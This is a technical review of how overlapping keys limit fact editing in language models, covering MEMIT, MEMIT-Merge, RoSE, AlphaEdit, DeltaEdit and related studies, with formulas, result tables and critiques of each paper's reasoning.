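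If n facts in a batch share one key, MEMIT's least-squares formula changes the output at that key by nh/(1 + nh) times the average of the n residuals, where h is the key's squared whitened length. Even when h is large, each fact gets only the average residual. If ten residuals have equal length and are at right angles to each other, each fact then gets a tenth of the change it needs, plus a tenth of each of the nine changes meant for the others. EMMET has no solution when facts share a key, because identical keys make its matrix singular.

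### One value for several facts

In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) measured how quickly the compromise fails. They took 100 relations from Wikidata and wrote each fact in the form "John Smith's doctoral advisor is Dennis W. Sciama". A control set kept the relations and objects but gave every fact a different person. MEMIT's success rate on the control set stayed nearly constant as the batch grew to 100 facts. When every fact was about John Smith, the rate dropped sharply with two facts in the batch and was below 50% with ten.

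They also varied the distance between keys by rewording the same facts. "John Smith's father is" and "John Smith's doctoral advisor is" have identical keys because both begin with the subject. "The name of the father of John Smith is" puts the relation first, so the relation can affect the key. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the average distance between two keys in a batch was 0 with the subject first, 10.5 with the relation first and about 26 when the subjects differed. Edits succeeded more often as the distance increased.

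This is fairly good evidence that overlap causes the failure, because the two John Smith sets contain the same facts. But the longer wording might make edits easier for some other reason, and the distance is Euclidean, which does not account for how heavily other keys use each direction.

MEMIT-Merge deals with overlapping keys by changing the values and leaving the keys alone. It groups the facts that share a subject and searches for one value that makes the model give all the right answers, by minimising the sum of their negative log-probabilities. Trained models already use one value for several answers about subjects such as the Space Needle. The table shows the percentage of successful edits in batches of 100.

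| Model | MEMIT, 100 subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject | Fine-tuning, one subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 30 | 55 | 26 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 | 52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 38 | 71 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 31 | 67 | 28 |

In smaller batches, where MEMIT's success rate fell to about 50%, the merged value succeeded more than 90% of the time. With 100 facts it roughly doubled MEMIT's rate but missed between 29% and 49% of the edits. Evidently, either one vector cannot encode a hundred new answers or the search cannot find a vector that does. Fine-tuning matched MEMIT-Merge on GPT-J and nearly matched it on Llama-3, but there it damaged unrelated facts, with specificity of 23% and 27% against 98% or more for MEMIT-Merge.

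### Reaching the same fact in another language

Translation is a demanding kind of rewording because the subject's name may have different tokens or be written in another script. In the cross-lingual study mentioned above, Verma and colleagues edited facts in English and tested them in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. After AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3.1-8B, efficacy on CounterFact was 97% in English and 90% in German, but only 54% to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

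The keys followed the same order. In Llama-3.1-8B, p from the English key to the German key for the same subject peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12, while for Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer. At layer 20, where they made their ROME edits, p was 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu. Two random directions in this model's key space would typically overlap by about 0.008, so an English edit doesn't affect the Urdu name of the same subject much more than it affects an arbitrary key.

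Editing facts in batches makes the problem worse. Verma and colleagues compared how much a translated key receives from its own fact's edit with how much it receives from the other edits in the batch, using the root of the summed squares in each case. The total from the other edits was 4 to 5 times as large for German and 8 to 20 times as large for Hindi and Urdu. Their MEMIT batches held 50 facts, so each fact had 49 competitors, and a typical competitor contributes as much as the right edit when the ratio is 7, the square root of 49. A typical wrong edit therefore contributed 1.1 to 2.9 times as much as the right one to a Hindi or Urdu key. Part of the reason must be that the right edit contributes so little, so the high ratios don't prove that the wrong edits leak more in these languages than in German.

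### A different value for each language

More overlap would solve the problem only if the English residual were what the other language needed. Verma and colleagues tested this by also editing each fact directly in the other language and comparing the two residuals. Write δ_E for the English residual and δ_T for the other one, and split δ_T into a part along δ_E and a part at right angles to it:

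δ_T = γδ_E + δ_⊥

The English edit delivers pδ_E to the translated key. The squared distance between what the key needs and what it gets, as a fraction of |δ_E|², is then

(γ − p)² + |δ_⊥|² / |δ_E|².

Changing the overlap affects only the first term. The second term was much larger in their measurements. In layers 16 to 20, δ_⊥ was about 0.9 times as long as the whole English residual, and it was still 0.77 to 0.80 times as long when they chose the best layer for each of 82 facts. They also could not predict the missing part from the English edit. Three kinds of regression on the English residual explained less than 4% of the variation in the other language's residual.

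The formula also implies that the best overlap is the one at which p equals γ, because that minimizes the distance. At layer 20, γ was 0.47 for German and 0.20 for Urdu, so delivering the whole English residual would overshoot in both languages.

Verma and colleagues then increased the overlap on purpose by fine-tuning layers 16 to 25 so that a subject's hidden vectors in different languages moved closer together. They then repeated the ROME edits. The table shows the results for edits made in English at layer 20, with efficacy in percent.

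| Tested in | p before | p after | γ after | Efficacy before | Efficacy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.858 | 0.486 | 72.6 | 61.2 |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.618 | 0.261 | 49.6 | 50.2 |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.517 | 0.223 | 46.7 | 59.2 |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.579 | 0.302 | 33.6 | 39.5 |

The overlap at least quadrupled in every language, but the edits transferred clearly better only in Urdu and Chinese, and transferred worse in German. In all four languages p ended well above γ. The fine-tuning also lowered the model's accuracy on XNLI, a multilingual reasoning test, by 4 to 8 points, so general damage may explain some of the disappointing results. The baseline was odd too, since the same English ROME edits scored only 50.8% in English but 72.6% in German, so the German score can't be due to transfer alone.

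Verma and colleagues conclude that overlap between keys is necessary but not sufficient for transfer, and that mismatched values are the main obstacle. Their table supports the first claim better than the second. With its averages, the formula gives a squared distance that rises from about 0.81 to 0.97 for Urdu, where efficacy improved most, and falls slightly for German, where efficacy dropped. Across facts, the distance also correlated only weakly with the loss in transfer, between 0.11 and 0.22.

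One explanation is that many different values lead a model to the same answer, so two residuals can point in quite different directions and both work. A control experiment on 21 facts supports this. For an English paraphrase of the edited sentence, δ_⊥ was 0.72 times as long as δ_E, although edits usually carry over to English paraphrases. The ratio was 0.83 both for German and for an inverted English sentence, which swaps subject and object ("The capital of X is Y" becomes "Y is the capital of X"). Edits tend to carry over to German but not to inverted sentences, so the size of the mismatch can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that inversion changes the subject, and with it the key. The mismatch was larger for Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, at 0.92 to 1.03, and may matter more there.

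### Neighbouring facts that should or should not change

When a fact is edited, its translations should always change too, but only some neighbouring facts should. A footballer's move to a new club should change the answer to a question about the player's league, but not one about the player's nationality. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of neighbouring fact for edits from RippleEdits, a benchmark for the knock-on effects of editing. They then made single edits to GPT-J with five methods.

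On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. The second rate was highest for AlphaEdit, at 71.2%. Losses on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are far smaller after one edit. Much of the gap is probably due to the facts to preserve in this test, which include other facts about the same subject, where the key can be identical.

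Huang and colleagues sorted the edits into thirds by the average raw cosine between the edited key and its neighbours' keys, separately for neighbours that should change and those that should not. Damage to the facts that should have stayed the same rose with similarity. Edits spread best to the facts that should have changed when similarity was moderate, and could spread less when the keys were most alike.

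They attribute the drop to neighbours with nearly equal keys often needing different values, as with John Smith. They prove a general version of this. In the simplest case, two facts have keys a distance d apart and need new values a distance D apart, so the edited matrix has to stretch the difference between the keys by a factor of D/d. When the keys are very similar and the values very different, this requires very large weights.

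These patterns are correlations, as Huang and colleagues say, and three groups per method give only a coarse picture. The tightness of clustering among the keys of the facts to be preserved predicted damage better than their similarity to the edited key did, though clustering is a property of the neighbourhood and does not measure its overlap with the edit.

They built an editor called JNO on these findings. It chooses the values for a whole neighbourhood at once and penalises very different values at similar keys. It also penalises residuals more heavily when the edited key resembles the keys of facts it should preserve. On Llama-3 8B, leaving out the first penalty lowered all three scores for wanted spread by about 11 points, and leaving out the second lowered the two preservation scores by 16 and 19 points. JNO also rejects the 3.7% of edits whose planned values fail a check, but the version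 that accepted every edit still beat the methods it was compared with on spread and preservation. Like MEMIT-Merge, JNO leaves the overlap between keys unchanged and fits the values to it.

### Choosing where to read the keys

Long texts also let an editor reduce the overlap directly by choosing where to read the keys. To teach a model a paragraph or a worked proof, AnyEdit (Jiang et al., 2025) cuts the text into segments of fixed length. It reads a key at the last token before each segment, finds a value there that makes the model produce the segment, and writes all the key-value pairs in one MEMIT update. The keys tend to be similar because they come from a single passage, often only a few dozen words apart.

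*AnyEdit++* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the resulting error. The disturbance at segment j is at most the sum, over the other segments t, of |δ_t| times |k_tᵀAk_j|, where A is an inverse of the second-moment statistics of ordinary text. The second factor is, up to scale, the whitened dot product that appears in p. Tian and colleagues also say that it is proportional to the ordinary cosine between the keys, but that holds only if A treats all directions alike, and A is designed to weight them differently.

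AnyEdit++ cuts the text at the tokens that the model finds least predictable, which tend to fall where a new thought begins. In one maths problem, the fixed-length method cut between "since 6 is the product of" and "2 and 3", while AnyEdit++ cut after the end of the sentence. The average similarity between the segments' texts fell from 0.594 to 0.509, and the keys in Llama-3.1-8B also became less alike.

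The edited models reproduced the target texts more closely. The average BLEU score, which measures matching word sequences from 0 to 100, rose from 72.6 to 75.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 81.8 to 85.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 42.3 to 50.1 for Llama-2 7B. The largest gain was on program code with Llama-2, from 50.8 to 70.5.

Less similar keys may account for part of this, but the new cuts also keep sentences and formulas whole. They place each edit immediately before a token that the model would otherwise be unlikely to produce, where Tian and colleagues argue an edit has the most control. The cuts also slightly improved the average scores of an editor based on fine-tuning, which had almost no room to improve because it already scored above 99.

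### Overlap that a network learns on purpose

AnyEdit++ assumes that the best keys are orthogonal. A trained network may do better with some overlap, at least between features. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues mostly used features that occur independently, and in them interference was noise for the network to filter out. Real features are correlated, and interference between correlated features can carry information.

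A network with one dimension can store two features that always occur together by giving each a weight of 0.71, the square root of one half. When both have the value 1, the stored number is 1.41, and multiplying it by 0.71 recovers 1 for each feature. Half of that value comes from the feature itself and half from interference by the other, so without the interference each feature would come back at half strength.

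Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed that this happens with real word statistics. They trained autoencoders, small networks that compress an input and reconstruct it, on records of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. The networks placed the months in a circle, with "Christmas" near "December", so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". They could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only input. They did much better on real passages, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". A nonlinearity at the output suppressed most false positives when the surrounding words appeared without it.

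The effect was strongest when the network had few dimensions for its many words, or when training penalised large weights. Language models face similar pressures, but Prieto and colleagues studied features in toy networks and did not edit any facts. Their results do not establish whether the keys of facts in a language model follow the same pattern.

If they do, that would help an editor only some of the time, because co-occurrence is a rough guide to which facts should change together. Lennon and McCartney appear in the same passages, so a network that learned from co-occurrence might give them overlapping keys. The overlap would help the network predict which words appear near each other. But an edit to Lennon's birthplace would then change McCartney's as well, even though one doesn't depend on the other.

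Removing all overlap would be no better. Hu and colleagues called editing lossless when p is zero between every pair of keys. Keys vary with context even when the subject stays the same, so if that condition also covered the keys of reworded prompts, an edit would hold for almost no wording except the one that produced its key. For example, an edit that changed Gazi University's location from Ankara to Glasgow would work for one prompt but usually fail when the prompt was reworded. How well a model takes edits depends on which keys overlap, so the average amount of overlap can't show it.

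## 2026: keys of different subjects measured as nearly orthogonal

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (March 2026), by Xiyu Liu, Qingyi Si and colleagues, is the strongest challenge so far to the view that overlapping keys limit fact editing. The team reported that keys of different subjects are nearly orthogonal in current models. If so, an edit to one subject barely affects another under any sensible formula, and the second-moment matrix C has little interference to prevent. They also argue that C does harm, because it keeps an edit from carrying over when someone asks about the fact in a new form. Their method, RoSE (Robust Same-subject Editing), replaces C with the identity matrix.

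### Facts that survive only in their original wording

The work began with a failure of MEMIT-Merge, which fits one value to several facts about a subject. The edited models correctly completed the sentences used for editing but often got the same facts wrong when asked a question. In one example, the team edited four facts about Imo State in Nigeria, placing it in Merthyr Tydfil in Wales. When asked where Imo State is, the model edited with MEMIT-Merge answered Poland.

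To explain such failures, the team measured two lengths on 200 samples from S²RKE, the same-subject benchmark, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

- The tolerance is the length of the longest random vector that they could add to the new value while the model still gave the new answer a probability of at least 0.9.
- The drift is the distance between what the edit adds at the original sentence's key and what it adds at the key for the same fact in a question or an instruction.

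They expect an edit to carry over when the drift is smaller than the tolerance, and they repeated the measurements on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Average length | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, one fact per subject | 92.9 | 10.2 |
| Tolerance, several facts merged into one value | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| Drift with C | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| Drift with the identity | 17.4 | 2.2 |

Replacing C brings the drift below the tolerance in Qwen but not in Llama, where the drift is still 2.2 and the tolerance is 1.7. It reduces the drift by a third in Qwen and about 15% in Llama, while merging several facts into one value cuts the tolerance by 75% in Qwen and 83% in Llama. By these measurements, the merging is a bigger problem than C. RoSE therefore has a second part that searches for the value using eight wordings of each relation, which raises the tolerance in Qwen to above 27.

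The comparison of drift with tolerance is also imprecise. With a single key and a single merged value, the drift lies exactly along the residual, so it removes part of the edit. Random noise is spread over all 3,584 entries of Qwen's hidden state, and noise of length 23.3 typically has a component of only about 0.4 along the residual. A model could therefore tolerate that much noise and still fail after a much shorter drift.

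### Cosines within and between subjects

In Qwen2.5-7B, keys for the same fact phrased as a statement, a question and an instruction had an average raw cosine of 0.88 to 0.92, while keys for different subjects averaged about 0.04. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosines were above 0.84 for the same subject and about 0.11 for different subjects. The average between subjects also stayed near zero in layers 7 to 11 of Qwen2.5-7B and in layers 15 and 17 of Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers.

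These cosines matter because of what the identity does to the formula. For a single key, RoSE's update is

Δ = δk_eᵀ / (1 + |k_e|²),

so the output at another key k_j changes by δ times (k_e·k_j) / (1 + |k_e|²). If the keys are long and of similar length, that share is simply their raw cosine. An average edit to Qwen would then move the output for another subject by about 4% of the residual, which is probably harmless.

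### What C does to a small difference

The argument that C does harm is easiest to see with two-entry keys. Suppose C comes from two stored keys, (10, 1) and (10, −1), which belong to different subjects. Both have a large first entry and differ only in the second. Suppose we then edit the first subject exactly, and its key in a reworded question is (10, 0).

| Key | Share of the residual with C | Share with the raw key as the row |
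|---|---|---|
| (10, 1), edited | 1 | 1 |
| (10, 0), same subject reworded | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| (10, −1), other subject | 0 | 0.98 |

C shrinks the first direction, so the small second entry accounts for half of the edited key's squared whitened length. The reworded key lacks that entry and receives only half of the edit, a problem called the "covariance trap". But the same shrinking keeps the edit away from the other subject, which would otherwise receive nearly all of it. C is essential when different subjects' keys have a cosine of 0.98 before whitening, but much less useful when that cosine is 0.04.

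The team also gives a proof that C magnifies drift, but the proof doesn't work. Let d be the difference between the reworded key and the edited key. The proof assumes that k_eᵀC⁻¹d is about zero, and concludes that the drift is about as long as C⁻¹d, which can be very long. For a single key, however, the drift is

|δ| |k_eᵀC⁻¹d| / (1 + h),

where h is k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e. If the assumption held, there would be no drift at all. The evidence for the trap is the measured fall from 26.1 to 17.4.

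Other work makes the mechanism plausible. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured whitened similarity in layer 5 of LLaMA-2 7B, scaled so that a key's similarity to itself is 1. Placing 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt lowered the similarity to between 0.2 and 0.9, and rephrasing the subject's name, as in "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", generally lowered it to below 0.4. A new name is a bigger change than a new sentence around the same name, so these figures are not directly comparable with the raw cosines of about 0.9. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) suggests that over-amplified directions may cause weak results early in a run of edits, but the matrix it considers is built from the edits, not from Wikipedia text.

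An editor can keep C and still reduce the drift. Yan and colleagues trained a small adapter that moves the keys of rewordings towards the edited key. It raised ROME's success on rephrased names outside the adapter's training data from 62.6% to 75.5%, but lowered specificity from 96.1% to 94.6%.

### Specificity without C

Replacing C did little damage to unrelated facts in the team's tests. The table gives scores on instruction-style questions from S²RKE, in percent.

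| Model | Specificity, no edit | Specificity, MEMIT-Merge | Specificity, RoSE | Efficacy, MEMIT-Merge | Efficacy, RoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.3 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 75.5 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3 | 65.2 | 64.8 | 75.1 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.0 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 75.4 | 83.2 |

RoSE lost more specificity than MEMIT-Merge on every model, but never more than one point, and it gained 8 to 12 points of efficacy. Part of that gain comes from the better search for values. Removing either half of RoSE lowered its efficacy, but each reduced version still beat MEMIT-Merge.

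This is an undemanding test of whether C is redundant. S²RKE has about five facts per subject, and RoSE edits a subject's facts together under nearly identical keys, so the matrix has received little more than one new key by the time specificity is tested. Even the methods that use C have barely changed the score by then.

RoSE's overall score on Llama fell from 67.3 after 20 sequential edits to 59.2 after 40, the longest run tested. On Qwen it still led the other methods after 40 edits, with 64.9. The overlap between keys may be one reason for the drop on Llama. If each edit adds 0.11 of its residual to an unrelated key, as Llama's average cosine implies, and the residuals point in unrelated directions, 40 edits add up to about 0.7 of a residual. At Qwen's average of 0.04, they add up to about 0.25. The two models also differ in how much interference they tolerate, so the cosines may not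 be the cause.

Earlier results on leaving out C are mixed. In Lin and colleagues' tests, ROME edits did more damage without C. The row in those edits points along the raw key, as RoSE's does for a single key. In the FisherEdit experiments, a uniform penalty matched AlphaEdit, but it was combined with protection for the keys of earlier edits, which RoSE lacks.

A method can evidently keep C and still work over very long runs of edits. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept MEMIT's objective, including C, but changed the sequential update to match the result of making all the edits in one batch. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, made one at a time, 91.3% of the edits held. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits and 70.5% after all 10,000.

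Two of their results nonetheless support the RoSE team's view. After 1,000 edits, efficacy was 98.8% but only 54.4% of reworded prompts gave the new answer, so C-based edits did carry over poorly. They also proved an upper bound on how fast the weights can grow when an editor ignores earlier edits. That bound rises as C's smallest eigenvalue shrinks, so directions that ordinary text hardly uses can let updates grow large.

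### When iPhone 16 changes iPhone 11

The RoSE paper also reports subjects that break the pattern. In Qwen2.5-7B, the raw cosine between the keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" was around 0.5. After the model was edited with RoSE to say that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, it named "Tesla CEO Elon Musk" when asked who released the iPhone 11.

The model edited with MEMIT-Merge, which uses C, made the same mistake and credited Musk's company, Tesla. The team concludes that dropping C doesn't make the problem worse. That is fair for this pair, but one pair can't show how often C would have separated two similar subjects. The pair does show that overlap between subjects can spoil an edit, as the 2024 account predicts, and that the average of 0.04 doesn't reveal such overlap.

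### Two measurements of different things

The 2024 study found that keys overlap in every model, and the 2026 study found that they are nearly orthogonal. The two studies measured different quantities in different places, so their findings do not necessarily conflict.

| | Hu and colleagues, 2024 | *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Overlap coefficient p, in whitened space | Raw cosine |
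| Layers | All layers; the largest pairs come from layer 0 | Layers 7 to 11, or 15 and 17 in the 14B model |
| Subjects | 128 easy CounterFact facts, with several near-duplicates | 200 samples from S²RKE |
| Statistic | Whole distribution, its kurtosis and the 20 largest values | Average |
| Finding | Average near zero, a few values up to 1 | Average near zero, about 0.5 for similar subjects |

The findings in the bottom row are compatible. Both teams found an average overlap near zero, and both found pairs of similar subjects whose keys overlap heavily. Their conclusions differ because Hu and colleagues relied on those pairs and the RoSE team relied on the average.

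The choice of space matters because an edit with C spreads according to p, while an edit with the identity spreads according to the raw inner product. Raw cosines of 0.04 are therefore weak evidence of how far a MEMIT edit spreads, and Hu and colleagues' coefficients are weak evidence about RoSE. In the earlier example with three keys, whitening made two orthogonal keys overlap.

Measured overlap also depends on the layer and the subjects. Hu and colleagues found that raw angles in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B did not tend towards 90 degrees, whereas the RoSE team's average cosine similarity of 0.11 for the instruction-tuned version of that model corresponds to 84 degrees. Both measurements use raw keys, so the difference in layers probably explains much of the gap. The large overlaps in layer 0, many of which come from shared last tokens, are as poor a guide as the last layer to overlap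 in the layers where people edit.

### What an average near zero leaves open

A low average cosine can hide harmful overlap between some keys. S²RKE has 4,503 subjects, which form about 10.1 million pairs. Suppose each subject had one close relative, like the two iPhones, with a raw cosine of 0.5 between their keys. Only about 2,250 pairs would be this close, and a random sample of 200 pairs would include one about 4% of the time. These pairs would raise the average cosine by about 0.0001, yet every edit with the identity would write about half of its residual at another subject's key.

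Yan and colleagues searched for that tail directly by going through about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text and keeping the unrelated tokens whose whitened keys were closest to those of CounterFact subjects. The nearest match for Michael Jordan was a passage ending in "Kobe", and the nearest for the BMW Z3 ended in "Toyota Celica". A search that large would find some close matches by chance, but those would not tend to be another basketball player or another sports car. The scores are raw whitened inner products, not divided by the edited key's squared length, so they don't give the share of an edit that would reach each token.

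The average also gives a lower bound on the spread, but no upper bound. The root-mean-square cosine is at least as large as the size of the average, so the typical raw cosine between subjects is at least 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random directions would typically have cosines of 0.007 and 0.008 in these models. The typical cosine between "nearly orthogonal" keys is therefore at least 5 times as large as between random directions in Qwen, and 13 times in Llama.

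A positive average means that the keys share a component. *SUIT* (2025) similarly treats a key as a combination of features specific to its subject and general features that respond to many subjects, and it edits using only the subject-specific part. C has a similar effect because it shrinks the directions that many keys use, while the identity leaves them unchanged.

The shared part is small for one edit, but it adds up over many keys. If a layer of Qwen2.5-7B stored 100,000 keys of equal length that overlapped as these subjects' keys do, an identity edit would cause a total squared disturbance of at least 160 times |δ|². The lower limit derived earlier for an average exact edit is about 4 times |δ|². This difference leaves room for a better choice of C to reduce the disturbance, though the total of 160 might consist of changes too small to alter any answer.

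The same arithmetic undermines the team's argument that AlphaEdit's projection is redundant. A new key lies in the null space of C only if its average squared inner product with the sampled keys is zero, which a small average cosine does not guarantee.

### A measurement that would settle the disagreement

The two teams could resolve most of this with one model and one set of keys. For every ordered pair of subjects, they would compute the share of an edit that reaches the second key, once with C and once with the identity, in the layers where people edit. The set should include random subjects, neighbours such as products in one line or people with the same surname, and several wordings of each fact, since that is where C has its disadvantage. They could then report the root-mean-square share and the largest few shares for each subject.

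They would then need to edit the model both ways, adjusting the size penalty so that both rules write the same fraction of the residual at the edited key. Otherwise a weaker edit would look like a more precise one. If C lowers the share that reaches close neighbours much more than the share that reaches rewordings, it is worth keeping. If both fall by about the same amount, as the iPhone example suggests, C only weakens the edit, and the identity would work as well with less computation. The test should cover thousands of edits and record which neighbouring answers change.

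## 2026: damage that key overlap does not explain

With AlphaEdit, much less of each edit reaches the keys of other edited facts than with MEMIT, but AlphaEdit also fails after a few thousand edits. The rest of the damage may come from written values that point in similar directions and from updates that grow as editing continues. Both causes still require some key overlap, but they can make even a small overlap severely damaging.

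### Shares multiplied by values

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, split each single-fact update into its residual and its row, δᵢuᵢᵀ. The share of edit i that reaches the key of fact e is sᵢ = uᵢ·k_e. After a series of edits, the output at that key has moved by

s₁δ₁ + s₂δ₂ + …

Without interference it would have moved by s_eδ_e alone. Cao and colleagues define the noise at fact e as the squared length of the whole sum minus the squared length of s_eδ_e. Multiplying out the square gives

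noise = the sum of sᵢsⱼ(δᵢ·δⱼ) over all pairs (i, j) except (e, e).

Every term contains at least one unwanted share, so the noise is zero if no other edit affects the key. Otherwise, the noise depends on the shares and on the dot products between the residuals.

If two edits have residuals of length 1, and at the first key the first edit's share is 1 and the second's is 0.2, the noise there is 0.4(δ₁·δ₂) + 0.04.

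| Second residual | Output change at the first key | Noise | Squared distance from the intended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction as the first | 1.2δ₁ | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| At right angles | δ₁ + 0.2δ₂ | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Opposite direction | 0.8δ₁ | −0.36 | 0.04 |

The noise is a flawed measure of damage because it is largest when the second edit strengthens the first and negative when the second edit removes a fifth of the first. The last column is a better measure, and in it value overlap has no effect until there are at least two interfering edits. The damage then depends on whether their residuals point in the same direction. If 100 other edits each have a share of 0.02, they move the output by two full residuals when they all write in the same direction, but by only 0.2 of a residual when they write at right angles to each other.

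### What DeltaEdit changes

DeltaEdit, by Cao and colleagues, keeps AlphaEdit's formula for the rows and changes only the search for new values. Before each edit, it measures how far earlier edits have moved the output at the new key. If that movement is unusually large compared with its running average, DeltaEdit restricts the new residual to directions orthogonal to the main ones that earlier edits wrote in. O-Edit applies a similar constraint to every edit.

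The table shows scores, as percentages, after 3,000 edits made one at a time. An edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's top prediction.

| Model | Method | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generality | CounterFact specificity | zsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 25.7 | 16.9 | 12.7 | 26.8 |
| | AlphaEdit | 85.9 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 93.2 |
| | DeltaEdit | 93.8 | 54.4 | 53.3 | 95.3 |
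| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | AlphaEdit | 77.1 | 53.9 | 17.6 | 94.5 |
| | DeltaEdit | 93.9 | 56.5 | 34.2 | 94.9 |

Cao and colleagues report a "16.8% improvement" over the strongest baseline, which is a gap of 16.8 percentage points between DeltaEdit and AlphaEdit on CounterFact with Llama-3-8B. DeltaEdit also nearly doubled specificity there. The gains on zsRE were small, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its more varied answers. CounterFact often repeats the same languages and cities as answers, so its residuals should overlap more. This explanation is plausible, but AlphaEdit also left little room for improvement on zsRE.

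The "strongest baseline" comparison also leaves out a strong competitor, because it used MEMIT without a history term. With that term, MEMIT outlasted AlphaEdit in Liu and colleagues' tests on the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

One example of leaking values comes from an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. Afterward, the Llama model edited with AlphaEdit wrote that she was born in Moscow and repeated it several times, while the model edited with DeltaEdit wrote that she was born in London. Moscow fits neither the old fact nor the new one, but it would fit an answer from an edit about someone else.

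DeltaEdit's constraint can exclude at most three-quarters of the hidden state's directions, so a long enough run of edits will reach its limit. In Llama-3-8B the limit is 3,072 directions, so a run of 3,000 edits stays just under it. In GPT-2 XL the limit is 1,200, but DeltaEdit still scored 93.8% after 3,000 edits, so passing the limit does not cause immediate failure.

### Small shares and runaway residuals

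AlphaEdit's average share at other edited keys was much smaller than MEMIT's on GPT-2 XL, but its performance still declined. Cao and colleagues also found that efficacy falls sharply once the noise passes a certain level. Noise and the number of edits rise together, so this pattern alone does not show that noise causes the failure. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, an earlier version of the paper, also give figures for Llama-3-8B:

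| Edits | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, average share | 0.0100 | 0.0064 | 0.0044 | 0.0023 |
| MEMIT, average share | 0.0215 | 0.0323 | 0.2001 | 0.4809 |
| MEMIT, noise | 1.79 | 2,781 | 20,370 | 111,939 |

AlphaEdit's average unwanted share at a key falls as edits accumulate, but the total still grows, from about 2 after 200 edits to about 7 after 3,000. If all the shares equalled the average, 3,000 residuals in the same direction would move the output by 7 times the length of one residual, while 3,000 at right angles to each other would move it by only 0.13 times that length. The same key overlap could therefore ruin an edit or hardly affect it, depending on the residuals' directions. Positive and negative shares cancel in the average, so the real movement could be larger than 0.13 even with orthogonal residuals.

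MEMIT has no history term, so the share between two facts depends only on their keys and on C, which stays fixed. If the keys had kept the same distribution, the average share would have stayed near 0.02 however many edits followed. It rose 22-fold, so the keys must have become more alike. Cao and colleagues edited layers 4 to 8, and damage in a lower layer changes the keys in the layers above it. Much of the overlap at 3,000 edits was therefore probably a result of the collapse.

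The noise also grew sharply before the shares did. Between 200 and 500 edits, the noise rose about 1,550-fold while the average share rose by half. Even if every residual had pointed in the same direction, the larger shares and extra edits would have raised the noise only about 14-fold. The rest must come from longer residuals or from a few very large shares that don't show up in the average.

### The condition number and the growth of updates

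Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, had already proposed a cause based on the size of the accumulated update. They derived an upper bound on how far a stored key would have to move for the edited matrix to keep returning the key's old value. This bound rises with the matrix's condition number, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. In LLaMA-2 7B, the largest one rose rapidly with editing while the smallest barely changed.

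The bound gives a possible mechanism, but it doesn't show that the actual disturbance grows as fast as the bound. The condition number also doesn't reflect some harmful changes. For example, multiplying the whole matrix by ten would make every output of the layer ten times as large but leave the condition number unchanged.

The growth of the largest singular value is itself partly an effect of overlap. Suppose an editor adds 100 single-fact updates of size 1:

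| Rows | Residuals | Total size of the sum | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles | At right angles | 10 | 1 |
| At right angles | Parallel | 10 | 10 |
| Parallel | At right angles | 10 | 10 |
| Parallel | Parallel | 100 | 100 |

Total size, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, grows even when nothing overlaps. The largest singular value grows only if the rows or the residuals overlap, and it grows fastest if both do. Ma and colleagues illustrate their theory with an editor that makes the same edit repeatedly, so both overlap.

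Overlap between fixed updates cannot explain how fast MEMIT's accumulated update grew in their measurements. Its largest singular value was 7.5 after 10 edits, 23.4 after 100 and 935 after 200. The last hundred updates must therefore have had an average largest singular value of at least 9, more than that of the first ten combined, so individual updates had become much larger. ROME edits a single layer, so its keys stay the same, and the largest singular value of its accumulated update was only 57.6 after 200 edits. The two methods also use different formulas, but the contrast fits a feedback loop in which edits to lower layers distort the keys and values that later edits depend on.

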